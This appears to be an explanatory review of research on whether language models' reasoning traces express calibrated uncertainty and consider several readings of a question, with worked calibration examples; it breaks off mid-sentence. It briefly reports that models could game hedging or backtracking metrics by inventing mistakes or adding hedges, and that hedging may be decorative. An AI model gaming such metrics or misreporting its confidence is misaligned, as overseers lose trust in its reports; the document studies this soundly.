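# Do language models' reasoning traces express calibrated uncertainty and consider several readings?

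## What would it mean for a reasoning trace to express uncertainty?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a maths problem, it may produce thousands of tokens of calculation, checking and revision before a line with the result. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

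Reasoning traces are full of hesitant phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one open reasoning model, notes that "wait" or "alternatively" often signals a change of mind. A person who wrote like that would probably be in doubt. Whether this is also true of a model is an empirical question, and it matters to anyone who uses a trace to judge how far to trust the final answer.

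### Where the hesitant tone comes from

Much of reasoning models' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The standard reward for reasoning depends only on the final answer, and is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. This is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though a plainer name is correctness-only RL.

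The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several responses to the same question, rewards each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO divides each response's distance from the average by the standard deviation, so a correct response gets about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's score, so in correct responses GRPO reinforces a "wait" that changed nothing as strongly as one that led to a corrected calculation.

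*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reward ignores doubt, since it gives a lucky guess the same score as knowledge and treats an abstention like an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about benchmarks. Under 0–1 scoring, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

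DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by RL alone, with rewards for accuracy and format, yet ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over the course of training. Perhaps reconsidering helps a model reach correct answers, in which case the reward indirectly reinforces it.

DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned R1, the released model, on thousands of traces with a conversational, human-like tone before its first round of RL. A later round of fine-tuning used about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered to keep only those that ended in a correct answer. One published example correctly solves a competition problem and contains "Hmm", "maybe", "Alternatively" and "Wait a second". DeepSeek-AI then fine-tuned smaller models on the same collection. Those models learned the phrases by imitation, which they could do without being uncertain.

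### Three reasons to be unsure

The question may be ambiguous, which Saparina and Lapata (2025) define as having several distinct interpretations (readings, for short) that lead to different answers. Their paper, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, gives the example of a database user who types "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". If the budget applies to both genres, the list contains only films that cost 20 million. If it applies only to thrillers, the list also includes every horror film, whatever it cost. Knowing more about films would not help the model determine which reading the user meant, so it has to ask or answer both.

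A question can also be clear but incomplete. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the game of twenty questions as an example. A player who knows only that the animal can swim cannot tell a penguin from a dolphin. The clue is unambiguous but leaves out a fact the player needs, and asking whether the animal has feathers would distinguish the two.

A question can also be clear and complete when the model does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model should look the date up or admit that it doesn't know, because asking the user what they meant would not help.

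Machine-learning papers often divide uncertainty into "epistemic" (from gaps in knowledge) and "aleatoric" (inherent in the task). *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) argues that this division fits language badly, since a clarifying question can remove the uncertainty that an ambiguous input creates. It also warns that variation between answers can wrongly suggest uncertainty. A model asked to name a desert animal may say "camel" once and "scorpion" the next time, but both answers are right and neither needs a hedge.

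To separate these cases, the same study built 539 matched triplets of questions. Each triplet has one version with a single correct answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that nobody can answer without clarification. The last kind combines ambiguous and incomplete questions. Across 16 ways of estimating uncertainty and five models, the unclear questions lowered the uncertainty estimates when they should have raised them.

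Models also misidentify the source of their uncertainty. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that they tend to label a query ambiguous and seldom report that they lack the ability to answer it. The words "this question is unclear" in a trace are therefore weak evidence that the question is unclear.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes that ambiguity depends on the model as well as on the question, because a model may know only one of several valid answers. Such a model has no alternatives to choose between, so its confident tone would accurately reflect what it knows, even though it doesn't know the other valid answers.

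### A probability is not a list of readings

A model can express doubt during its reasoning or after its answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models either to emit a special marker at a shaky reasoning step or to write a confidence score for the final answer. The score helps a user decide whether to accept the answer, but it cannot show which step went wrong. Hedges in an ordinary trace also appear during the reasoning, but the model wasn't trained to use them to mark shaky steps.

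Calibration is the natural standard for stated confidence. Of all the answers to which a model assigns 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Calibration is separate from considering several readings. Suppose that, for requests like the one about films, the reference answer follows each reading half the time. A model that always writes one query and gives 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on these requests, even though its output never mentions that the budget might apply to one genre or to two. If another model spells out both readings, picks one and gives 95% confidence, its confidence is far too high, because it will be right only half the time.

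There is little reason to expect that training a model to express calibrated uncertainty will also teach it to consider several readings, or the reverse. Damani and colleagues reward accurate probabilities but don't reward the model for naming a reading. Saparina and Lapata train a model to give an answer for each reading, but not to assign probabilities to the readings or answers.

A model may detect an ambiguity without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) had models judge whether questions were ambiguous, then posed the same questions in the ordinary way. Models that identified the ambiguity when asked about it mostly did not mention it otherwise. A trace without hedges may therefore come from a model that could have flagged the problem.

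### Measuring calibration on ten answers

In symbols, confidence is perfectly calibrated if Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value c. Two common measures express how far a model falls short. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten of them. For each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is the best value for both. Here are ten invented answers:

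| Answer | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 2.41, so the Brier score is 0.241. Two confident mistakes account for 1.62 of that total.

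For ECE, the answers fall into three bins. At 0.9 confidence, the model is right 3 times out of 5, a gap of 0.3. At 0.6 it is right 2 times out of 3, a gap of 0.067, and at 0.2 it is never right, a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.21.

If the model had written 0.5 next to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because half of them are correct. That is a perfect score, even though the 0.5 carries no information about any particular answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 0.6. A constant confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

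The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) explain it in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The table contains 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (13 + 4) / 25 = 0.68. A constant confidence of 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

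*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that the Brier score is sensitive to both qualities. It puts the informative model slightly ahead, at 0.241 against 0.25. The score also favours stating the true probability. If an answer has a true chance p of being correct and the model states q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. The second term doesn't depend on q. For the film request, where p is one half, that term is 0.25, so the model can't lower its expected error below 0.25 by changing its stated confidence, but it can by finding out what the user meant.

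Discrimination is harder to obtain than calibration in practice. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC on realistic factual questions clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that withholds doubtful answers has to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model had shifted probability among a few confidence values it often used, without learning which of its answers were wrong.

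Researchers have to convert a word like "maybe" into a probability before they can apply the Brier score or ECE to it. AUROC requires only a ranking, so they can compute it from a measure as crude as the number of hedges in a trace.

### Five tests for more than style

A model could still score well on one of these measures because of a writing habit. It might have learned to write "perhaps" when a question looks hard, whether or not it is uncertain. Five conditions together would make that explanation hard to defend.

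1. Hedging rises on ambiguous inputs and not on clear ones. This calls for matched versions of the same question, since otherwise topic and difficulty vary along with ambiguity. A model that hedges everywhere fails, however humble it sounds.

2. Hedging predicts error. Answers that follow a doubtful trace should be wrong more often than answers that follow a confident one. Length is an obvious confounder here, because hard problems produce long traces and long traces contain more of every word.

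3. Hedging matches internal confidence, an estimate of the model's certainty from token probabilities, hidden states or repeated sampling. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this agreement faithful calibration, and it does not depend on whether the answer is right. A model that gives three birthdays in three attempts should sound unsure. One that gives the same wrong date every time may sound sure and still pass.

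4. The behaviour transfers to new tasks. Damani and colleagues, for instance, trained on one question-answering dataset and then measured calibration on six others. A phrase that a model has merely attached to one kind of question should lose its meaning elsewhere.

5. Changing the expressed doubt changes the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) sets out the logic for traces in general: insert a hint into the trace, and if the answer moves, the trace has a causal role. If the answer stays put, the trace may be decoration.

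*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on the causal condition. They cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and tracked its confidence. In three open models, the final answer typically became fixed at a single sentence, well before the trace ended. This happened after 13–23% of the tokens for Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Much of the hedging in these traces came after the answer was fixed, and removing it made almost no difference to the answer.

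Before the lock-in, gpt-oss-20b passed through other answers in many traces, which it held with an average probability of 0.69 and later dropped. Separate traces for the same maths problem tended to include the same discarded answers. That looks like real consideration of alternatives, so a count of hedges should separate those written before the lock-in from those written after it.

"Almost no difference" needs a qualification. Scalena and colleagues also corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 95% of runs if the changes came after the lock-in and in 61% if they came before. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%. Errors after the lock-in can therefore change more than a quarter of answers, even if the model could have done without that text.

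*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must decide whether to intervene or hold back, found that shortening a trace changed many decisions, but that part of the change came from disrupting the expected format. The content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest effect when compared with a control that used neutral filler text. An experiment that deletes every "maybe" from a trace therefore needs to replace each one with neutral text of the same length.

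## How are hedges and alternative readings measured?

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words from a fixed list. This is practical for thousands of traces, and anyone who uses the same list gets the same count. But the count depends heavily on the list, and researchers have built their lists in quite different ways.

### Building a word list

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, drew their list of phrases expressing doubt from correct solutions to maths problems, written by four open reasoning models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to pick out 2,788 solutions in which the model had started with a wrong approach and then switched to another. GPT-5 then sorted these by what had prompted the switch. In 2,006 of them, it was a visible error, such as a negative angle. In the other 782, the model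 had expressed only a vague suspicion that something was wrong. From each of those 782, GPT-5 extracted the short phrase that most directly expressed the doubt, such as "wait, maybe".

Kim and colleagues chose nine words, which they call epistemic tokens. "Wait" was the most common, at 73.0%, followed by "maybe" at 32.9%. "Check" and "actually" were each between 10% and 13%, while "alternatively", "seems", "might", "perhaps" and "hmm" were each below 9%. The percentages appear to be shares of the 782 cases. They add up to more than 100 because one expression of doubt can contain several of the words.

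The figure for "wait" means that most of these expressions of doubt contained the word, not that most uses of "wait" express doubt. Suppose that 73 of 100 passages expressing doubt contain "wait", and 200 passages that express no doubt also contain it. Only 73 of the 273 passages with "wait", or 27%, would then express doubt. Kim and colleagues treat the nine words as practical indicators of where doubt is likely, and they give an example of a "Hmm" that expressed no doubt.

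The sample also includes only solutions that reached a correct answer, so the list may be missing phrases that models use when their doubt doesn't lead to one.

### Where word lists fail

Some lists count words that don't express doubt. A list that includes "but" to catch changes of direction will also count "the root is positive but less than 1", which is a confident statement. "Check" can introduce a routine verification at the end of a calculation, even when the trace expresses no doubt about the result.

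Lists also miss doubt that is expressed in other words. For example, "I'm not sure" contains none of the nine epistemic tokens. When Kim and colleagues blocked all nine during generation, the models sometimes wrote "hold on", "it's possible that" or "another way to see this" instead. A count of the nine tokens would be zero for such a trace, even though the trace still expresses doubt.

Training data affects which words a model uses, so a difference in how often two models write "perhaps" partly reflects what they were trained to imitate. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on LIMO, a set of 800 worked solutions from reasoning models in which "wait" appears 77 times per solution on average and "perhaps" is fairly rare. The fine-tuned models relied mainly on "wait", while the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces also used "perhaps" heavily when they struggled.

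van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, set words of doubt against words of confidence. They asked four models to assign blame in personal conflicts that people had posted on Reddit, and to explain each verdict. Their score for an explanation is

(confidence words − uncertainty words) per 100 words.

Confidence words include "clearly" and "definitely", and uncertainty words include "perhaps" and "seems". A 200-word explanation with one confidence word and five uncertainty words scores (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. One limitation of the score is that an explanation with five words of each kind scores zero, the same as one with none.

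Unlike a raw count of hedges, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's method accounts for length and compares each explanation with another about the same conflict, produced after they reworded the original post or changed its point of view.

### Why a raw count is not enough

Trace length can distort a raw count. On problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, Kim and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "wait" 75% more often than one with 14 billion. They take this as a sign that the smaller model was more uncertain. But the smaller models also wrote longer responses, and all the models wrote more on harder problems, so length alone may explain some of the increase.

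Here are invented figures for two models that answer ambiguous questions and matched clear versions of the same questions:

| Model | Version of the questions | Hedges per trace | Words per trace | Hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ambiguous | 24 | 2,400 | 1.0 |
| A | Clear | 12 | 1,200 | 1.0 |
| B | Ambiguous | 9 | 600 | 1.5 |
| B | Clear | 3 | 600 | 0.5 |

Counting hedges on ambiguous questions alone can misrepresent how a model responds to ambiguity. On these questions, model A hedges 24 times and model B 9 times. A's traces contain twice as many hedges on ambiguous questions as on the clear versions, but they are also twice as long, so its hedging rate doesn't change. B's traces are the same length on both versions but contain three times as many hedges when the question is ambiguous, so only B's hedging rate rises with ambiguity.

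Dividing by length can also mislead. A's traces may be twice as long because it solves the problem once for each reading, which is the behaviour researchers want to detect. A model might also state its doubt three times at the start and then calculate. Those three hedges are 1 per 100 words in a 300-word trace and 0.1 per 100 words in a 3,000-word trace, though the doubt is the same. It is safer to report the count, length and rate together, and to read some of the traces.

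### Asking a judge model

Researchers often use a judge model to check whether a trace weighs two different possibilities, because no list of words can show this. A judge model is a language model that reads another model's output and scores it according to written instructions.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, as a doctor does with symptoms. It then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to analyse one model's reasoning traces. For each measure below, Gemini had to quote every instance it found, and the score is the average number of instances per trace.

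| Measure | What the judge counts | What it should ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Branchiness | Passages that explore distinct explanations of the same observation | Rewordings of one explanation, lists of the given options, alternatives that the model rejects at once |
| Differential elimination | Alternatives that the model rules out for a specific reason | "Option B is incorrect" without a reason |
| Backtracking | Points where the model recognises an error and changes direction | A "however" that only marks a contrast |
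| Uncertainty markers | Words and phrases that signal doubt or probability, such as "probably", "might" and "it is unclear" | Factual mentions of risk, phrases such as "based on the information provided" |

One of their examples shows how the measures differ. Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily, and the model has to decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. The trained model reasons that he would have to be looking up at the sky to see a shooting star, but he is looking into the fountain, so he likely threw in a penny. By the definitions above, that is one elimination and one uncertainty marker ("likely"). There is no backtracking, because the "but" does not correct an error. Branchiness is less clear, because the model works out what the shooting star would imply, but the question supplied both options and the model quickly rejects one.

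Branchiness also doesn't quite measure how many readings a model considers. A doctor who wonders whether a fever comes from pneumonia or bronchitis is considering two explanations but only one reading of the question. To study ambiguous questions, a researcher would have to rewrite the judge's instructions to focus on different meanings of the question.

Salimi and colleagues in one place describe their measure of uncertainty markers as the "density" of hedging, but their appendix defines it as the mean number of occurrences per trace. Because they do not divide by length, longer traces can raise it. The instructions also cover words like "often", "typically" and "roughly", but a model that writes "pneumonia often causes a fever" may be completely sure of both that statement and its diagnosis.

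Before training, the model averaged fewer than one marker per trace, which is also oddly low for a definition that includes "could" and "usually". The traces may have been short and unusually direct, or the judge may have missed many instances.

The result can depend on which list a researcher uses. "Wait, let me check" contains two of Kim and colleagues' epistemic tokens but no uncertainty markers as Salimi and colleagues define them. "It is probably about 12" contains none of Kim and colleagues' tokens but two of Salimi and colleagues' markers.

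Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would strengthen their conclusions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked their judge against two people, who labelled 100 traces by whether they contained verification, such as testing a conclusion against the facts or considering another interpretation. The labellers also rated any verification as strong if it could have changed the verdict, and as weak if it was only "surface hedging" without real reconsideration.

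The two people agreed on whether verification was present in 94.9% of cases. Part of that would happen by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.90, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. For the distinction between strong and weak, kappa was 0.77.

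Agreement between people and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was lower, with a kappa of 0.75 for the presence of verification and 0.66 for its quality. A judge can therefore distinguish real checking from decorative hedging reasonably well, at least for moral dilemmas, but a small difference between two models could come from the judge's mistakes.

### Which measures can a model game?

A measure that works for describing traces may stop working once training rewards it. When choosing what to reward, Salimi and colleagues rated seven measures on whether improving them would help with each training task, and on how easily a model could raise them by changing its style, length or formatting without reasoning any better.

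They judged backtracking and uncertainty markers especially easy to game, since a model could invent mistakes to correct or add "perhaps" to high-confidence claims. They instead rewarded evidence coverage, which is the share of the question's details that the trace connects to its explanation, and directionality, which is whether the reasoning runs from the evidence towards an explanation.

The difference makes sense because every extra "perhaps" raises a count of hedges, without limit, while evidence coverage cannot exceed 1. Once a trace has explained every detail, more text doesn't raise the score. Wordiness can still inflate coverage, since a longer trace has more chances to mention each detail and the judge has to decide whether a mention is an explanation. The ratings are estimates of risk, and testing them would require training a model with a reward for hedging and seeing what it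 wrote.

The ratings matter even for experiments that never reward hedging. If a model can raise a score by changing its style, training that changes its style for another reason can also raise the score. An increase in uncertainty markers after training is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than an increase in eliminations, because an elimination must include a reason that refers to the evidence.

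### Finding changes of direction without counting words

PivotTrace, a method from *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), uses attention weights instead of word lists or judges. These weights are the numbers inside a model that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Later tokens tend to draw unusually strongly on the tokens where the model retracts a claim and starts a different line of reasoning.

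For each token, PivotTrace averages the attention it receives from tokens 20 to 100 places later. It excludes closer tokens because their attention mostly reflects grammar and word choice. The method uses only the 20% of attention heads (the model's parallel attention units) that attend furthest back by this measure. It then identifies sharp peaks, which must reach the 95th percentile of the attention signal, stand out from their surroundings and be at least 10 tokens apart. More peaks were associated with a lower rate of correct answers.

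This method can detect a change of direction that isn't marked by any listed word, but it needs the model's internal attention weights, which companies do not provide for closed models. It also doesn't remove the problem of trace length. The paper's abstract refers to "pivot density", but the method sorts questions by the number of peaks, and a longer trace has more candidates for a peak because about one token in twenty reaches the 95th percentile.

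### Scoring a set of answers

Whether a model gives several readings is easier to measure in its final output than in its trace, provided that someone has listed the valid answers. Saparina and Lapata report three scores for this:

- Recall is the share of reference answers that the model gives.
- Precision is the share of the model's answers that match a reference answer.
- Full coverage is the share of questions for which the model gives every reference answer.

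The request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget has two valid database queries, one for each reading. Possible outputs would score as follows:

| Output | Recall | Precision | All reference answers given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid query | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Both valid queries | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| One valid query and one wrong one | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Both valid queries and three wrong ones | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |

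If recall were the only measure, a model could score well by always listing as many answers as possible. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five answers, and their ambiguous questions have between two and three reference answers on average, so a model could often find them all by guessing widely. Clear questions reveal this guessing. If only one answer is right and the model gives it along with four others, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 0.2.

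Measuring alternative readings also requires a way to decide whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. For database requests, Saparina and Lapata run the queries and compare the results. This test is objective, but a wrong query can happen to return the right rows. For questions about a passage of text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways, they use a small judge model, Qwen3 4B. In training, they pair each of the model's answers with at most one reference answer, so repeating an answer earns no extra credit.

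Precision also depends on how complete the reference list is, because an answer based on a sensible reading that no annotator thought of counts as wrong. All three scores apply only to answers. If a model considers both readings of the film request in its trace but then gives only one query, recall is still 0.5.

Papers use the word "coverage" differently. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to give several answers at once and call one of their measures coverage. Their formula divides the number of correct answers by the number of answers the model gave, which makes it a form of precision. But they also describe it as the average number of correct answers per set, and some of their results on programming tasks are above 1, which the formula does not allow.

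### Confidence in a set of answers

A model can also attach a probability to each answer in a set. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model assigns a confidence of 0.40 to tuberculosis and 0.30 each to pneumonia and bronchitis.

Their multi-answer Brier score is the ordinary Brier score averaged over the answers in the set. For K answers with confidences q₁ to q_K, it is

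(1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is not. If only tuberculosis is correct, the squared errors are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.09, and the score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18.

A lower Brier score is better, but a low score does not mean that the set of diagnoses is useful. If all three diagnoses were wrong, the errors would be 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and the score would improve to 0.113. The model gave each diagnosis less than an even chance, so its probabilities are closer to the outcome when all three are wrong than when some are right. Researchers therefore need to report the Brier score alongside a measure of how many answers were right.

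Set-level calibration error, or set ECE, measures whether a set of answers as a whole is as reliable as its confidences imply. It works like ordinary ECE, except that a set counts as correct if it contains at least one correct answer. This requires a single confidence for the whole set, and the right formula for combining the individual confidences depends on the task.

If only one answer can be correct, the probabilities add up. The set confidence is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.0, which means that the model is certain that one of the three is right. If several answers can be correct, as in the medical data that Puri and colleagues use, they calculate the chance that at least one is right:

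1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.30) = 1 − 0.294 = 0.706.

The choice can determine whether a model is judged overconfident or underconfident. Suppose it gives these same confidences for each of 100 patients, and 80 of the sets contain a correct diagnosis. The model is overconfident by 0.2 if the set confidence is 1.0, but underconfident by about 0.09 if it is 0.706.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the diagnoses are independent, meaning that learning one is right would not change the chances of the others. Illnesses with similar symptoms are probably not independent. Without that assumption, the same three confidences allow any set confidence from 0.4 (if pneumonia and bronchitis are correct only when tuberculosis is too) to 1.0 (if exactly one of the three is always correct). A poor set ECE could therefore result from the formula as well as from the model.

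The number of answers in a set also affects these scores. Suppose the model adds a fourth diagnosis with a confidence of 0.05, and it is wrong. That adds only 0.0025 to the total squared error, but the total is now divided by four instead of three, so the Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.136.

This makes it hard to compare a model that lists three different answers with one that answers three separate times and may repeat itself, so Puri and colleagues use only the top answer for such comparisons. In the example, the top answer is tuberculosis, which has a Brier score of 0.36 if it is correct, no matter how many other diagnoses the model lists.

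## Is the confidence that reasoning models state calibrated?

The reasoning models of early 2025 usually stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. On most tests they were still better calibrated than comparable models that answer without a long trace. Studies of them can seem to contradict each other, partly because some compare two models while others compare one model's confidence with its own accuracy.

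### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two were the factual sets TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and the other four were the maths and non-maths questions from the multiple-choice benchmarks SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The researchers prompted each model to solve the problem, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three reasoning models tended to skip reasoning about their confidence, so the researchers inserted an opening sentence that made them do it.

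In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better than the non-reasoning model on every calibration measure. In the other three, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. The published scores for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every question set, which is probably a copying error. Leaving out either model would make the count 27 of 30, which would not change the conclusion.

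The factual questions are the most informative, because a long trace hardly changes accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 71.8% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on R1's output, got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. The instruct model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. The reasoning model used a wider range, though its stated confidence was rarely below 55%.

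Reasoning models can score better than their non-reasoning counterparts and still be badly calibrated. On the non-maths questions from SuperGPQA, the reasoning models had Brier scores (lower is better) between 0.275 and 0.385, compared with 0.416 to 0.459 for the non-reasoning models. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than any of these models.

### Better answers can look like better calibration

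In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the calibration of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five benchmarks, without comparing them to non-reasoning models. They asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 using four different prompts, and the choice of prompt made little difference. On the three benchmarks where calibration was worst, the models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even when the answer was wrong.

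Calibration error also depended heavily on accuracy. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between the two was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four models. A model that always states 90% confidence would produce Gemini's pattern. Its ECE would be 0.05 on a benchmark where it is right 85% of the time and 0.6 on one where it is right 30% of the time.

This matters for interpreting the gains that *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found on reasoning tasks. The paper compared instruction-tuned models with models fine-tuned on reasoning traces and models that had also gone through RL for reasoning. Each model reasoned step by step, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows some of the results on 60 AIME maths competition problems, each attempted five times by each model. The last column estimates average confidence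 as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if a model is overconfident in every bin.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction tuning | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% |
| Skywork-32B | The same, followed by RL | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction tuning | 23.0% | 0.570 | 80% |
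| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and RL | 68.0% | 0.136 | 82% |

R1's ECE is less than a quarter of V3's, yet the two models seem to have been about equally confident. The difference is that R1 solved far more of the problems. Accuracy doesn't explain all of R1's advantage, though, because R1 also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.798.

Skywork seems to have become more cautious. Its implied confidence is 20 points below that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model its developers started from. On SuperGPQA, however, the estimated difference is only 3 points.

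The two models were about equally accurate on TriviaQA, so accuracy can't explain that result. The same calculation suggests that average stated confidence fell from about 85% to 77%.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Zeng and colleagues found a less favourable pattern on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.623, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a worse ECE of 0.702, and Skywork, after RL, had an ECE of 0.624. Only the much larger DeepSeek models showed a clear improvement, from 0.515 for V3 to 0.324 for R1.

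The reasoning models also declined to answer far less often. On SimpleQA and a second factual benchmark, FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B left 76 and Skywork left 63. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B attempted questions that Qwen2.5-32B had declined, it was right only 3.7% of the time. Its ECE on those questions was 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%.

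Yoon and colleagues compared the same two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found the reasoning model better calibrated on factual questions. One reason for the difference is how hard the questions are. Both models answer more than 70% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 5–7% of SimpleQA questions. A model that rarely states a confidence below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA but will be overconfident on SimpleQA.

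Another reason is that Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for questions that a model attempted, so Qwen2.5-32B's score leaves out the questions it declined, on which it was probably weakest. This explains at most part of the gap, because the reasoning model still had the higher ECE on questions that both models attempted (0.640 against 0.591).

Calibration also depends on how researchers ask for confidence. Zeng and colleagues also tried a two-turn prompt, in which the model answers first and then assesses its answer. This cut Qwen2.5-32B's ECE on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289, but raised DeepSeek-R1's on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551. Both changes are larger than most differences between models, so scores from studies with different prompts are hard to compare directly.

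### Which parts of a trace improve calibration?

In one of several tests to find out where the gains came from, Yoon and colleagues cut off traces at each tenth of their length and made the model give an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the trace went on, though their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement, and some became less calibrated.

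In another test, they removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and asked it for a new answer and confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces to take out hedges, or to take out alternatives and backtracking so that only the text supporting the final answer remained. The results on TriviaQA were:

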